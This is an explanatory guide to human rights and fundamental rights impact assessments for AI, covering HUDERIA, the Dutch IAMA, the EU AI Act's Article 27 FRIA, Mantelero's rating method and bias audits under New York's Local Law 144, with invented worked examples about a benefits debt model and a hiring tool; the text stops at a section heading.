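A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) measures a project's effects against internationally recognised rights, such as the rights to privacy, a fair hearing and social security. Everyone has these rights, so an HRIA also covers people an equality impact assessment can miss because their only disadvantage is a low income.

### How severe is a wrong debt?

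Suppose a city's benefits office uses a model to find claimants it may have overpaid. Staff usually accept the result, and the office starts deducting the money from the claimant's next payment. The model wrongly identifies 40 of the 80,000 claimants as owing money.

The three parts of severity in the United Nations' Guiding Principles bring out different things about this mistake.

The *scale*, or gravity, of the harm is high because someone who lives on £900 a month and loses £300 may have to choose between rent and food.

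The *scope* is small across all claimants, since 40 people are only 0.05 per cent of them, but it could be much larger within one group. If 30 of the 40 are among 300 agency workers whose wages change every week, one in ten of those workers gets a false debt. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) uses the term "level of exposure" for this proportion. It also counts how long people feel the effects as part of scope.

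The third part is how far anyone can *remedy* the harm. The office can refund £300 in a day, but a refund won't get the claimant's flat back if she has already lost it, and if she has killed herself, nothing can remedy that. It also depends on the claimant's circumstances, since someone with savings or family who can help may recover within a month.

An impact doesn't have to be high on all three to count as severe. The false debts affect few people, but they are grave and sometimes irreversible, so the office should deal with them before a fault that sends 20,000 people a confusing letter.

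### Whether benefits to others can cancel the harm

The model might also save the office £2 million a year, which it spends on paying new claims faster. A simple cost-benefit analysis could subtract the losses to 40 claimants from the gains to thousands and approve the model. In an HRIA, those gains don't cancel out the harm to the 40. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's good works do not offset its failure to respect human rights. The same reasoning applies to the benefits office, so it still has to address the false debts. Having an official check each debt before the office takes any money would prevent most of the harm and might preserve most of the savings.

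Human rights law forbids torture whatever the benefits, but it lets governments limit other rights, including privacy, when the limit is lawful, necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to it. Preventing overpayments could justify collecting claimants' wage records, but taking money from people who owe nothing would be much harder to justify, especially when a simple check would prevent it.

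The Council of Europe's method, HUDERIA, is more permissive than this. The team judges early on whether the system's benefits outweigh its risks. It must also consider whether the use is incompatible with respect for human rights, in which case the system shouldn't be used, whatever its benefits. But HUDERIA contains no test for incompatibility, and a team under pressure to find £2 million could decide that the false debts, though regrettable, are compatible with human rights.

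### Context-based risk analysis

HUDERIA began in a Council of Europe committee that worked from 2019 to 2021. The committee commissioned the original proposal from the Alan Turing Institute, which is why parts of HUDERIA resemble the Institute's stakeholder impact assessment. The method has four elements, followed by repeated review. A team may reorder the elements or use only some of them.

The first element is the context-based risk analysis (COBRA). The team describes the system, its purpose and the people it may affect, then looks for *risk factors*, which are conditions that make harm more likely, whether or not they cause it. The table pairs some risk factors with invented findings about the debt model.

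| Context | Risk factor | Debt model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | A history of unfair treatment in the data | Inspectors used to investigate agency workers more often, so agency workers have more recorded debts. |
| Design and development | A feasible alternative to AI | Employers could report wages weekly, which would prevent many overpayments. |
| Design and development | Known flaws in the system it replaces | The old system counted back pay as new income. The model learned from its decisions. |
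| Deployment | Staff who can't tell when to intervene | Staff have three minutes per case and accept 97 per cent of the results. |

The team then lists the rights and institutions the system could affect. For example, false debts could affect the right to social security, and also the right to a fair hearing if the office treats the model's output as proof. For each impact and each affected group, the team makes a first estimate of scale, scope, reversibility and probability.

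HUDERIA also covers damage to democracy and the rule of law, which an ordinary HRIA may leave out. A system that spreads false information about polling stations could damage an election even if no voter can prove that it stopped her voting. The Council of Europe suggests giving particular weight to wide and long-lasting effects when rating such damage. For human rights, it suggests considering both grave harms to a few people and lesser harms to many.

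The Council of Europe's method doesn't prescribe a formula for combining the ratings. A team could treat any irreversible harm as high risk, or it could multiply scores, as the UK Government's toolkit does, though multiplying can understate the risk of a rare catastrophe.

### Triage

At the *triage* stage, the team can stop the assessment if harm is unlikely or insignificant, abandon the system if it is incompatible with human rights, or continue to the other elements.

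The "zero questions" help the team decide whether the system should exist at all. They include whether existing processes would solve the problem better, whether the impacts would be fair across groups, whether the data are good enough, whether there are enough staff and money to manage the risks, and how someone might misuse the system. The team should pay particular attention to the *marginal* risk, the risk that AI adds to what people already face. If the old system produced 60 false debts a year, a model that produces 40 is an improvement, but the office should still fix those 40.

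Triage saves a team from writing a long report on a low-risk system such as a spelling checker. But a bad assessment is most likely to go wrong at this stage, because consultation with affected people normally comes afterwards. A team that knows nothing about agency work could miss the false debts, rate the system as low risk and never meet anyone who could correct the mistake.

### Engagement, assessment and mitigation

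In the second element, *stakeholder engagement*, the team identifies who may be affected, considers its own blind spots, sets objectives, chooses a method and carries it out. The Council of Europe calls the step about blind spots "positionality reflection". For instance, if nobody on the team has lived on benefits, they may not realise that a claimant could be afraid to dispute a debt. Under HUDERIA, the team or the authorities decide whether to consult anyone.

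In the *risk and impact assessment*, the team looks more closely at the systems that triage has marked as risky. It first works out how each harm could happen. With the debt model, an employer might pay two weeks' wages at once. The model would treat this as a rise in income, an official would accept the result, and the payment system would deduct the money. The team then rates the impacts again using what it has learned.

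This second rating includes effects that build up over time or across systems. A claimant with a false debt might also get a lower score from the city's housing model because she is behind with her rent. The benefits team and the housing team could each record a moderate harm, even though she loses both her income and her place in the housing queue in the same month.

The fourth element is the *mitigation plan*. HUDERIA ranks the possible responses in this order:

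1. **Avoid** the harm, for example by not using the model on people with irregular wages.
2. **Mitigate** it, by having an official phone the claimant before making a deduction.
3. **Restore** the person to her earlier position, by refunding the money and persuading the landlord to drop the eviction.
4. **Compensate** her, if nothing else is possible or effective.

The order matters because compensation is often the easiest option for an organisation to budget for. An office that set aside £50,000 a year for wrongly accused claimants would be starting with the last option on the list. The plan should also name who is responsible for each measure and, where appropriate, explain how people can seek a remedy. The team can then return to the zero questions with better evidence.

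The organisation continues its reviews until it retires the system. A new benefits law, a change in how employers record wages or a new use for the scores could each make the first assessment outdated. HUDERIA suggests more frequent reviews where conditions change quickly, but it sets no deadlines.

### What the Model adds

HUDERIA consists of a *Methodology*, which describes the process above, and a *Model*, which contains practical materials for carrying it out. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* page, the Committee of Ministers approved the Methodology in February 2025 and the first part of the Model a year later.

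The Model turns the general instruction to look for risk factors into 34 numbered entries, of which ten concern the system's application, sixteen its design and development, and eight its deployment. It also describes 17 areas of concern, from physical integrity and education to property, the environment and democracy, with examples of AI risks and the relevant treaty articles for each. Another list matches these areas to sectors. A small team without a human rights lawyer would get most of its practical help from these lists.

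Some of the examples could mislead such a team, though. The Model illustrates "short-term" effects with a chatbot that a city housing office uses to answer tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices. But a wrong answer could cause a tenant to miss the deadline to contest an eviction, and the effects could last for years. The example of a "small" number of people is a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, run by a charity with 60 employees. That is a fair description of its scope, but a wrong answer about a shelter could be fatal.

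The Model is also incomplete. The combined text that the Council of Europe published in April 2026 included practical materials only for the risk analysis. The Council of Europe planned to add guidance on roles and responsibilities and on stakeholder engagement later that year. It doesn't present the existing materials as best practice or minimum standards, so a team can't prove its assessment is adequate by showing that it went through all 34 entries.

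### Legal position

HUDERIA is guidance with no legal effect. It accompanies the Framework Convention, a treaty on AI that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The treaty doesn't require anyone to use HUDERIA, and the Council of Europe doesn't intend courts or governments to use it to interpret the treaty.

Article 16 of the Convention contains a separate duty to assess AI. It applies to *states*, which must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must

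- take account of a system's context and of how severe and probable its impacts are,
- consider the views of people whose rights it may affect, where appropriate,
- apply repeatedly over the system's life,
- include monitoring and documentation, and
- require testing before first use and after significant changes, where appropriate.

States must also assess whether some uses need a ban or moratorium.

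A government has a lot of freedom in how it does this. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report on the treaty, it can sort AI systems into risk categories by law, require the organisations that build or use them to do assessments, or combine the two. It can also limit the duty to certain kinds of system. The drafters reasoned that each state knows its legal and social conditions best. The benefits office would therefore have to check whether its country's law requires it to assess the debt model.

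The Convention covers public authorities and private companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The treaty doesn't cover national defence. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law.

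The Convention had not come into force by 23 October 2026, although some websites state that it did so in November 2025. On that date, the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the UK, the US, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still needed.

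The Convention's entry into force may not change much for project teams in the EU. When the EU ratified the Convention, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through the AI Act. According to EU Monitor, the European Commission had proposed using the Act as the only means of implementing the Convention in the EU. A deployer there will therefore need to check its duties under the Act, including the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, before it considers HUDERIA.

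### Did the Council of Europe answer its early critics?

While the Council of Europe was still designing HUDERIA, the non-profits Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law warned in *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* that it could become "performative". They argued that an HRIA doesn't create accountability by itself, because nobody has to act on the document it produces. An organisation could even use an HRIA to justify a system it had already decided to build. The two groups also noted that public HRIAs in technology had mostly covered whole platforms, usually after launch.

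The table compares their main requests with the final text.

| Request | Final HUDERIA text |
| --- | --- |
| Cover the system's whole life, from first idea to use | Yes, until the organisation retires it |
| Study the social setting as well as the technology | Yes, throughout |
| Make the assessment compulsory and define what triggers it | No |
| Send it to a public body that can demand changes | No |
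| Publish the results | Suggested, not required |
| Give vulnerable groups real power, such as votes or a veto | No. The team can decide not to consult them |
| Let affected people judge how severe an impact is | No. They can contribute, but the team gives the rating |
| Allow people to challenge the assessment itself | No. The plan may include remedies for harm |
| Treat an uncertain impact as more severe, not less | No general rule |

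The Council of Europe took most of their advice about what a team should consider, but very little about who should be able to stop a project. The Convention fills a small part of this gap by requiring states that ratify it to set up independent oversight and let people complain about violations of their rights. But a body that oversees compliance with the treaty doesn't have to read or approve the assessment of a particular system.

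A veto would be difficult to apply to the debt model. Claimants waiting for their first payment might want the model and agency workers might not. Somebody would have to decide which group gets the veto and who speaks for that group. Review by an outside body has fewer of these problems, and data protection law already includes a version of it for projects whose residual risk is high. HUDERIA's lack of outside review is therefore harder to defend on practical grounds than its lack of a veto.

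HUDERIA also lacks a rule on uncertainty, which matters because a team bases its estimate of probability largely on the information it has that a harm is likely to occur. An office that has never counted its false debts has little such information and could record a low probability. The Model partly guards against this by treating untested technology as a heightened risk that calls for extra safeguards, such as independent review or a supervised pilot. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law would have gone further by having the office assume the worse outcome until it had counted its false debts.

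They also asked how triage can identify a risky system before anyone has assessed it. The Council of Europe adopted a short first analysis, which is a sensible response. It would work better if the team had to speak to at least a few affected people before deciding that the system was safe enough to skip the rest of the assessment.

### The Dutch version

The Netherlands has had its own method since 2021, the Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA, "human rights and algorithms impact assessment"). Researchers at Utrecht University developed it for the Dutch interior ministry. By then the country was dealing with a scandal in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

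In the first three parts, a team discusses why it wants an algorithm, what data and techniques it will use, and what staff will do with the output. The fourth part concerns fundamental rights and has seven steps:

1. Identify the rights that the algorithm affects.
2. Find any specific laws that protect them.
3. Judge how serious the interference is.
4. State the aims of the algorithm.
5. Consider whether it would achieve them.
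6. Consider whether something less intrusive would also work.
7. Decide whether the aims justify the interference.

For the debt model, this order has an advantage over HUDERIA's broad comparison of benefits and risks. The team must describe what a false debt does to a claimant before it discusses the £2 million. If a phone call before each deduction would achieve nearly the same savings, the team should discover this at step six, before the final weighing. The method still depends on an honest answer at step three, since a team that calls the interference "minor" will find it easy to justify.

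In 2024, Utrecht researchers published *IAMA in Actie*, which draws lessons from 15 assessments at Dutch public bodies. Such lessons can show which questions teams find difficult. Testing whether IAMA prevents harm would require a comparison with similar unassessed systems, or at least a record of what each team changed because of the assessment.

IAMA is guidance. In 2022 the Dutch House of Representatives passed a motion calling on the government to make human rights assessments compulsory before public bodies use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them. A motion puts political pressure on ministers but creates no duty for public bodies such as benefits offices. Article 27 of the AI Act will create that duty for some Dutch public bodies.

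## The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the AI Act will require some organisations that use high-risk AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The assessment covers the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, equal treatment, social assistance and a fair trial. The European Commission's first draft of the Act did not include this duty. The European Parliament added it in June 2023, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *Zooming in on AI*.

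The duty falls on deployers because they know how they will use a system and on whom. A company that sells the same debt model to twenty cities can't know that officials in one of them have three minutes per case.

### Who must do a FRIA

The AI system must be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the deployer must be

- a public body,
- a private organisation that provides public services, or
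- any organisation that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance.

Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. Article 27 also leaves out AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product. A public hospital might therefore not need an FRIA for a medical device that uses AI to read scans.

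| Deployer and use | FRIA? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A council in an EU country scores benefit claims | Yes | It is a public body, and decisions about benefits are on the list |
| A private employer screens CVs | No | Recruitment is on the list, but the employer is not a public body and provides no public service |
| A bank scores people who apply for loans | Yes | Credit scoring brings in any deployer, public or private |
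| A private company runs a public hospital's emergency department and uses AI to decide which patients to see first | Yes | It provides a public service, and emergency triage is on the list |

Some commercial guides wrongly say that ordinary private employers need a FRIA. Secure Privacy's *FRIA Guide* opens with a company that has used AI to rank job applicants for 18 months, and says that Article 27 applies to it. Compliance Kit's *FRIA Template for Annex III, 4 (Employment AI)* makes the same mistake and adds a quarterly review that isn't in the law. These employers do have other duties under the Act, such as telling applicants about the system, and will probably need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). A public university that screened CVs with the same software would need a FRIA.

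The bank needs a FRIA if it uses AI to score a person's credit, but not if it uses AI to detect fraud or screen its own job applicants. A shop that uses AI to score customers' credit before letting them pay in instalments could need one too.

Private companies that provide public services are the hardest to classify, because the Act doesn't define "public services". Its introductory recitals, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, give education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice as examples. A company that runs a state-funded school clearly provides a public service, but it is much less clear that one selling maths tutoring to parents performs a task in the public interest, even though it works in education. For companies that qualify, the duty seems to cover every listed use, so a company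 running an emergency department, for example, would also need a FRIA to screen nurses' CVs with AI.

### The six required contents

*Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-risk AI Systems* gives the current text of the article. The table applies the article's six requirements to the benefits office's debt model, assuming the office is in an EU city. The entries are invented.

| Required content | Debt model |
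| --- | --- |
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | The model compares benefit payments with wage records. An official reviews each result before the office recovers any money. |
| How long and how often it will use the system | Every night for two years, until the contract ends. |
| The people and groups it is likely to affect | All 80,000 claimants, especially the 300 agency workers whose wages change every week. Claimants' children are also at risk. |
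| The specific risks of harm to them, given the provider's information | The provider warns that the model is less accurate for irregular pay. A false debt could leave an agency worker unable to pay her rent. |
| Human oversight | Officials have 15 minutes per case and can reject any result. A manager rechecks 20 accepted results a month. |
| What the deployer will do if the harm happens, including governance and complaints | Stop deductions on the day of a complaint and refund mistakes within two days. The head of benefits can suspend the model. |

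The third requirement fills a gap in the DPIA. A group can be "likely to be affected" even if the system has never processed its members' data, as with the residents who lost their advice centre.

The list also omits alternatives to the system and whether its benefits justify the interference with people's rights, both of which the Dutch method covers. The sixth requirement concerns what the deployer will do once a risk has *materialised*, so a team could promise quick refunds and say little about preventing false debts. However high the risk, the assessment doesn't oblige the deployer to stop or, as a DPIA can, to consult a regulator first.

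### Notification and updates

The deployer must do the assessment before first using the system. It must then notify the *market surveillance authority*, the national body that supervises compliance with the Act, and send it the completed template. Article 27 doesn't require the authority to approve the assessment or the deployer to wait for a reply. A deployer may be exempt from notifying if an authority has allowed a system to skip the usual checks for an exceptional reason, such as public security.

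Other regulators may also read the assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets a national equality body request documents from the market surveillance authority if the body needs them for its work. The authority must obtain them from the deployer if necessary.

In similar cases, a deployer can rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider. This saves work when a city uses the same model in two offices, but the offices may be less similar than they look. If officials have 15 minutes per case in the first office and three minutes in the second, the first office's assessment is a poor guide to the second office.

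The deployer must update the information when it "considers" that one of the six elements has changed. There is no fixed review date, so an office that never counts the false debts it issues may never notice that the information needs updating.

### When the duty starts

The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The 2026 amendment didn't change which deployers must do the assessment or the six things it must contain, but it lets deployers refer to the relevant parts of a DPIA instead of repeating them.

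Organisations have longer to comply for systems already in use. If the city starts using its debt model in November 2027, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, because the model is for a public authority. A bank that starts using a credit model that month has no deadline unless the model's design later changes significantly.

The exemption may reach further, because the amendment's recitals base it on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. On a literal reading, a bank could buy a credit model in 2029 that another bank had used since 2026, and never need a FRIA for it if the design stayed the same. The relevant recital deals mainly with providers, and this result fits badly with an assessment meant to examine how each deployer uses a system, but a bank's lawyers could reasonably make the argument.

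### The Commission's draft template

On 16 November 2026, the Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will fill in. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, wrote it with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the structure of the six required contents. A team can therefore start collecting answers before the template is final.

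An explanatory notice accompanies the draft and covers three matters on which deployers need help:

- **Which deployers need a FRIA.** The tutoring company needs a clear answer to this.
- **When they must do it.** The bank that buys an older model needs to know whether it is exempt.
- **How the duty relates to the provider's own duties.** The provider of a high-risk system must already manage risks to fundamental rights. The city should use what the provider has found, but the provider can't assess how tired officials will handle the results.

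Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also gave deployers until 4 December 2026 to apply to test the template on one of their own systems. If too many apply, it plans to balance the group by sector, size and country. Organisations that volunteer probably know more about FRIAs than most, so other deployers may find the template harder to use than the volunteers do.

Deployers will have to use the template once it is final, whereas the European Data Protection Board's DPIA template is optional for now. The Commission will also turn its template into an online tool. A single form will make it easier for an authority to compare assessments and notice, for example, that many deployers gave the same vague answer about human oversight.

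### Mantelero's method: rating each right separately

Article 27 requires deployers to identify risks but gives no method for rating them. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, has developed one. He proposed the main elements of a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024). In May 2026, the Commission's research department published his advice for scientists applying for EU funding, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026).

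The note isn't official EU guidance, and its legal research predates its publication. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the note cites only the 2024 version of the Act and that Mantelero last checked its web sources in May 2024. The note could still influence projects because, under its checklist, ethics reviewers should request a FRIA if a proposal lacks one.

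Mantelero argues that a DPIA is not enough, even though it should already cover all of people's rights. He finds that in practice assessors justify their decisions in terms of data protection and pay little attention to anything else. A DPIA of the debt model might show that the wage records are accurate and secure but hardly mention eviction.

In his method, the team describes the system, identifies the rights it could affect and gives each right four ratings, from low to very high:

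- *Probability* is how likely the harm is.
- *Exposure* is how many of the people concerned it could reach.
- *Gravity* is how bad the harm would be for them.
- *Effort* is how hard it would be to overcome or reverse the harm.

In the joint DPIA and FRIA form from dpdenxarxa.cat, probability and exposure give the *likelihood*, gravity and effort give the *severity*, and likelihood and severity together give the overall risk to the right being assessed. The form counts the number of people affected as part of likelihood, whereas the United Nations' test counts it as part of severity. Under the form, a harm to one family is therefore just as severe as the same harm to a thousand families.

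The debt model affects the right to social assistance, among other rights. The table below shows how the team might rate the risk to agency workers. Both the ratings and the way they combine are invented.

| | Before safeguards | After safeguards | Reason for the second rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | High | Low | An official rings the employer before the office takes any money |
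| Exposure | High | High | The model still checks nearly every agency worker |
| **Likelihood** | **High** | **Medium** | |
| Gravity | High | Medium | The office never deducts more than 5 per cent of a payment |
| Effort | High | Medium | A refund within two days should arrive before the rent is due |
| **Severity** | **High** | **Medium** | |
| **Overall risk** | **High** | **Medium** | |

The residual risk is medium. The city must then decide whether to accept it or reduce it further, for example by leaving agency workers out of the model.

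Exposure, like scope, depends on which group the team rates, and it would be low across all 80,000 claimants. The ratings in the second column also depend on the safeguards working. If employers don't answer the phone and officials approve the debts anyway, the probability is still high.

The team repeats the process for every other right that the model could affect, such as privacy and non-discrimination, and keeps the results separate so that a very high risk to one right stays visible. Mantelero doesn't convert the levels into numbers or average them across rights. If a team scored low as 1 and very high as 4, a very high risk to social assistance and a low risk to four other rights would average 1.6, which looks harmless. The team could reduce the average further by adding rights that the system barely affects.

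Separate ratings don't make the judgements more objective, though. One assessor may call the loss of a week's food money "medium" and another "high", so the team should write down its reasons.

### The Catalan tool

The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, has turned the method into free software. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes the first version, released on 7 October 2026. The user describes the system, selects the affected rights and gives each one four ratings. After the user adds safeguards, the program recalculates the residual risk and exports a report in PDF or Word.

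The software follows a model that APDCAT presented to the Catalan parliament in January 2025. Mantelero led the group that wrote it. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues, 2025), the Croatian edition, lists staff from CaixaBank and a city council among its authors. The group tested the model on four real cases, and Mantelero's university said the cases showed that teams could work faster without long checklists.

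APDCAT called its model the first in Europe to be applied to specific cases. That is true only if a FRIA is defined narrowly, because Dutch researchers had already published lessons from 15 assessments that used a similar method.

The program differs from Mantelero's written advice mainly in convenience. A small council doesn't have to look up each combination in a table, and its data stays on its own computer. But the program can't check whether the ratings are right, and APDCAT warns that the results "depend on the information and assessments entered by the organization".

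The report also won't replace the Commission's template once that becomes compulsory. The city could use the Catalan tool to work out its risks and then copy the findings into the official form.

### Is the scope too narrow?

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope. In the clearest example, a private employer whose software rejected hundreds of disabled applicants would need no FRIA, while a council that used the same software to hire two gardeners would need one.

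*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum, so national authorities can demand stricter scrutiny before an organisation uses a system. If this is right, a country could fill some of the gaps itself. But a job applicant's protection would depend on where she lived, and governments worried about losing business may be unwilling to act first.

The provider that sells the CV software must also manage the software's risks to fundamental rights. This gives some protection against a biased product, but less against an employer who tells managers to interview only the top five names.

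### Can deployers assess themselves?

As with a DPIA, the deployer rates its own risks, and nobody has to check its answers before it starts using the system. Many deployers may also not know how to rate them. FRA (2025) interviewed people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI and found that many don't know how to assess risks to rights.

The best argument for self-assessment is that an outside body would know much less about the deployer's work. Through notification, the authority also receives every completed template without having to ask, which does not happen with most DPIAs. A deployer may be more careful if it knows an official could compare its answers with later complaints. Notification can have this effect only if the authority has people to read the forms, and FRA wants governments to give oversight bodies enough money and staff.

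Deployers that breach their general duties under the Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the list of breaches that carry these fines doesn't include Article 27, which requires the FRIA. In most cases, each member state will have to decide what happens to an organisation that skips its FRIA. Member states can also decide how far to fine public authorities.

Involving affected people could reveal some of what the deployer overlooks. The Act's recitals say that deployers "could" involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and charities where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require it. ENNHRI (2025), a network of national human rights institutions, wants meaningful engagement throughout the process. Mantelero, by contrast, stressed the importance of an expert-based assessment at an October 2024 FRA meeting on the template's design,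 according to DigiMed's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025).

An assessment of the debt model needs both an agency worker, who can explain that two weeks' wages sometimes arrive at once, and a lawyer, who can explain that taking the worker's rent money may breach her rights. Deployers that want help with consultation can use a guide to FRIAs from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights.

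### Will the public see the results?

Article 27 doesn't require anyone to publish a FRIA. ENNHRI wants meaningful transparency and an effective remedy.

Public authorities will have to register their use of high-risk AI in an EU database, and the entry must include a summary of the FRIA's findings. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists the registration duty alongside the FRIA. Agency workers would learn from a useful summary that the model is less accurate for them, but they would learn little from a statement that the office had identified and addressed all relevant risks.

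The bank doesn't have to register its use of the system, so its customers may learn nothing about the assessment. For police, migration and asylum systems, the entry goes into a non-public part of the database and doesn't include the summary of the assessment. As a result, the people a mistake would harm most will often be the least able to find out what risks the deployer expected.

### Is it too much work?

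Others think the Act already requires too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it overburdens high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. She criticises the Act as a whole, but the FRIA is a good example of the burden, since many deployers will have to write one as well as a DPIA.

FRA's director, Sirpa Rautio, replies in a press release that assessing these risks is "good practice and good for business", because it creates legal certainty and helps build trustworthy AI. That may be true for a bank that avoids a discrimination scandal, but the argument is less persuasive for a town with four IT staff and a system that turns out to be harmless.

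The extra work should be modest for a deployer with a good DPIA, which can refer to the parts that overlap and concentrate on the remaining rights. A deployer that treated its DPIA as a formality will have more to do, though it should have done much of that work already. The Commission's test of the template could replace some of this guesswork if the AI Office records how many hours each participant needs and whether participants change anything as a result of the assessment.

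## Bias assessment and bias audit

An impact assessment can warn that a system may treat some groups worse than others, but the team also needs evidence of whether it does and why. In a *bias self-assessment*, the project team looks for ways unfairness could enter its own work. In a *bias audit*, an auditor measures the system's outputs and compares them between groups. The team can begin a self-assessment before it has any software, but an audit cannot begin until the system has produced outputs.

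### Looking for sources of bias

Suppose a retailer wants a model to read applications for warehouse jobs and choose which applicants to interview. Its team could use the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness* (2023), a workbook from the same series as the stakeholder impact assessment. The workbook divides fairness into six kinds, roughly one for each place where bias can enter. The findings in the table are invented.

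| Kind of fairness | What the retailer's team might find |
| --- | --- |
| Application | The model saves managers time, but rejected applicants can't find out why. |
| Data | Managers used to hire few women, so the model has few examples of women who did well. |
| Model design and development | The model predicts who will stay two years, which counts against people who left to have a baby. |
| Metric-based | The team has measured overall accuracy, but not whether one group suffers more of the mistakes. |
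| System implementation | Recruiters have a minute per application and accept every rejection. |
| Ecosystem | No bus reaches the warehouse before the early shift, so people without cars rarely apply. |

Under system implementation, the workbook covers three ways staff can misuse even a good model. They may trust it so much that they miss its mistakes, follow it when the application in front of them contradicts it, or distrust it and ignore its sound advice.

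The team plans a response to each bias it finds. It also writes a *fairness position statement*, which records the measure of fairness it chose and why. The reasons matter because the measures can conflict, and a team that chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its system look fairest.

The engineering association IEEE (2024) offers a free standard for the same purpose, IEEE 7003-2024. Its main document is the *bias profile*, a record of the team's decisions about bias. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the team keeps this record from the first design until the organisation retires the system. The standard also covers how to choose test data, how to stop users misreading the results, and where not to use the algorithm. The retailer might record that a model built on warehouse applications must not sort applications for office jobs.

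IEEE distinguishes harmful bias from "productive bias", such as a preference for applicants with a forklift licence. The distinction is useful but doesn't settle difficult cases. If local employers have mostly trained men to drive forklifts, the same preference keeps women out, and the team has to decide whether new hires need the licence from their first day.

Both methods are voluntary, and both depend on what the team notices. A team that drives to work may never think about the bus.

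### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The best-known compulsory bias audit comes from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect in July 2023. It bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has audited them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

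The auditor calculates a *selection rate* for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selects. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If the retailer's tool selects 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women, the calculation is:

- Men: 80 ÷ 200 = 0.40
- Women: 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30
- Impact ratio for women: 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75

Under the *four-fifths rule*, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and this tool's ratio is 0.75. The rule is a rough guide, and courts don't use it as the legal test of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the retailer could publish its result and go on using the tool, although a rejected woman could still bring a claim under discrimination law.

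The ratio also does not measure whether a gap could be due to chance. Even if the tool did not tend to favour men, a gap at least this large would turn up about 5 per cent of the time with this many applicants. A much larger employer might interview 40 per cent of 20,000 men and 36 per cent of 15,000 women. At the men's rate, 600 more women would have got an interview, even though the ratio of 0.9 looks comfortable.

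When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median for the whole sample. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises this measure because employers set their own thresholds. If the retailer interviews only the top 5 per cent, nearly everyone interviewed could be a man even though men and women are equally common above the median.

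Local Law 144 requires figures for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Here are the same 350 applicants, split by race as well.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White men | 120 | 48 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 80 | 32 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 90 | 33 | 37% | 0.92 |
| Black women | 60 | 12 | 20% | 0.50 |

The tool selects 81 of 210 white applicants and 44 of 140 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.81, so it passes the audit by race alone. It fails the audit by sex, with a ratio of 0.75. Most of the problem is with Black women, whom the tool selects at half the rate of men of either race, although the audit by sex suggests a problem for women in general.

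Bias is harder to measure in small groups. Suppose five Native American people also apply and the tool selects one, giving them a ratio of 0.52. If it had selected two, they would have had the highest selection rate of any race. An auditor can reasonably say that five people are too few to support a conclusion, and the city's rules allow the audit to leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. But the same few groups keep falling below that threshold. Gerchick and colleagues found that audits frequently gave no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

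Some applicants don't state their sex or race. If another 50 people left the question about sex blank, and all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 200 and the ratio would fall to 0.56. If the tool had instead selected all 50 of these women, the ratio would rise to 1.19. Neither extreme is likely, but an auditor who reports 0.75 without the range overstates how certain the result is.

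### Why two fair measures can conflict

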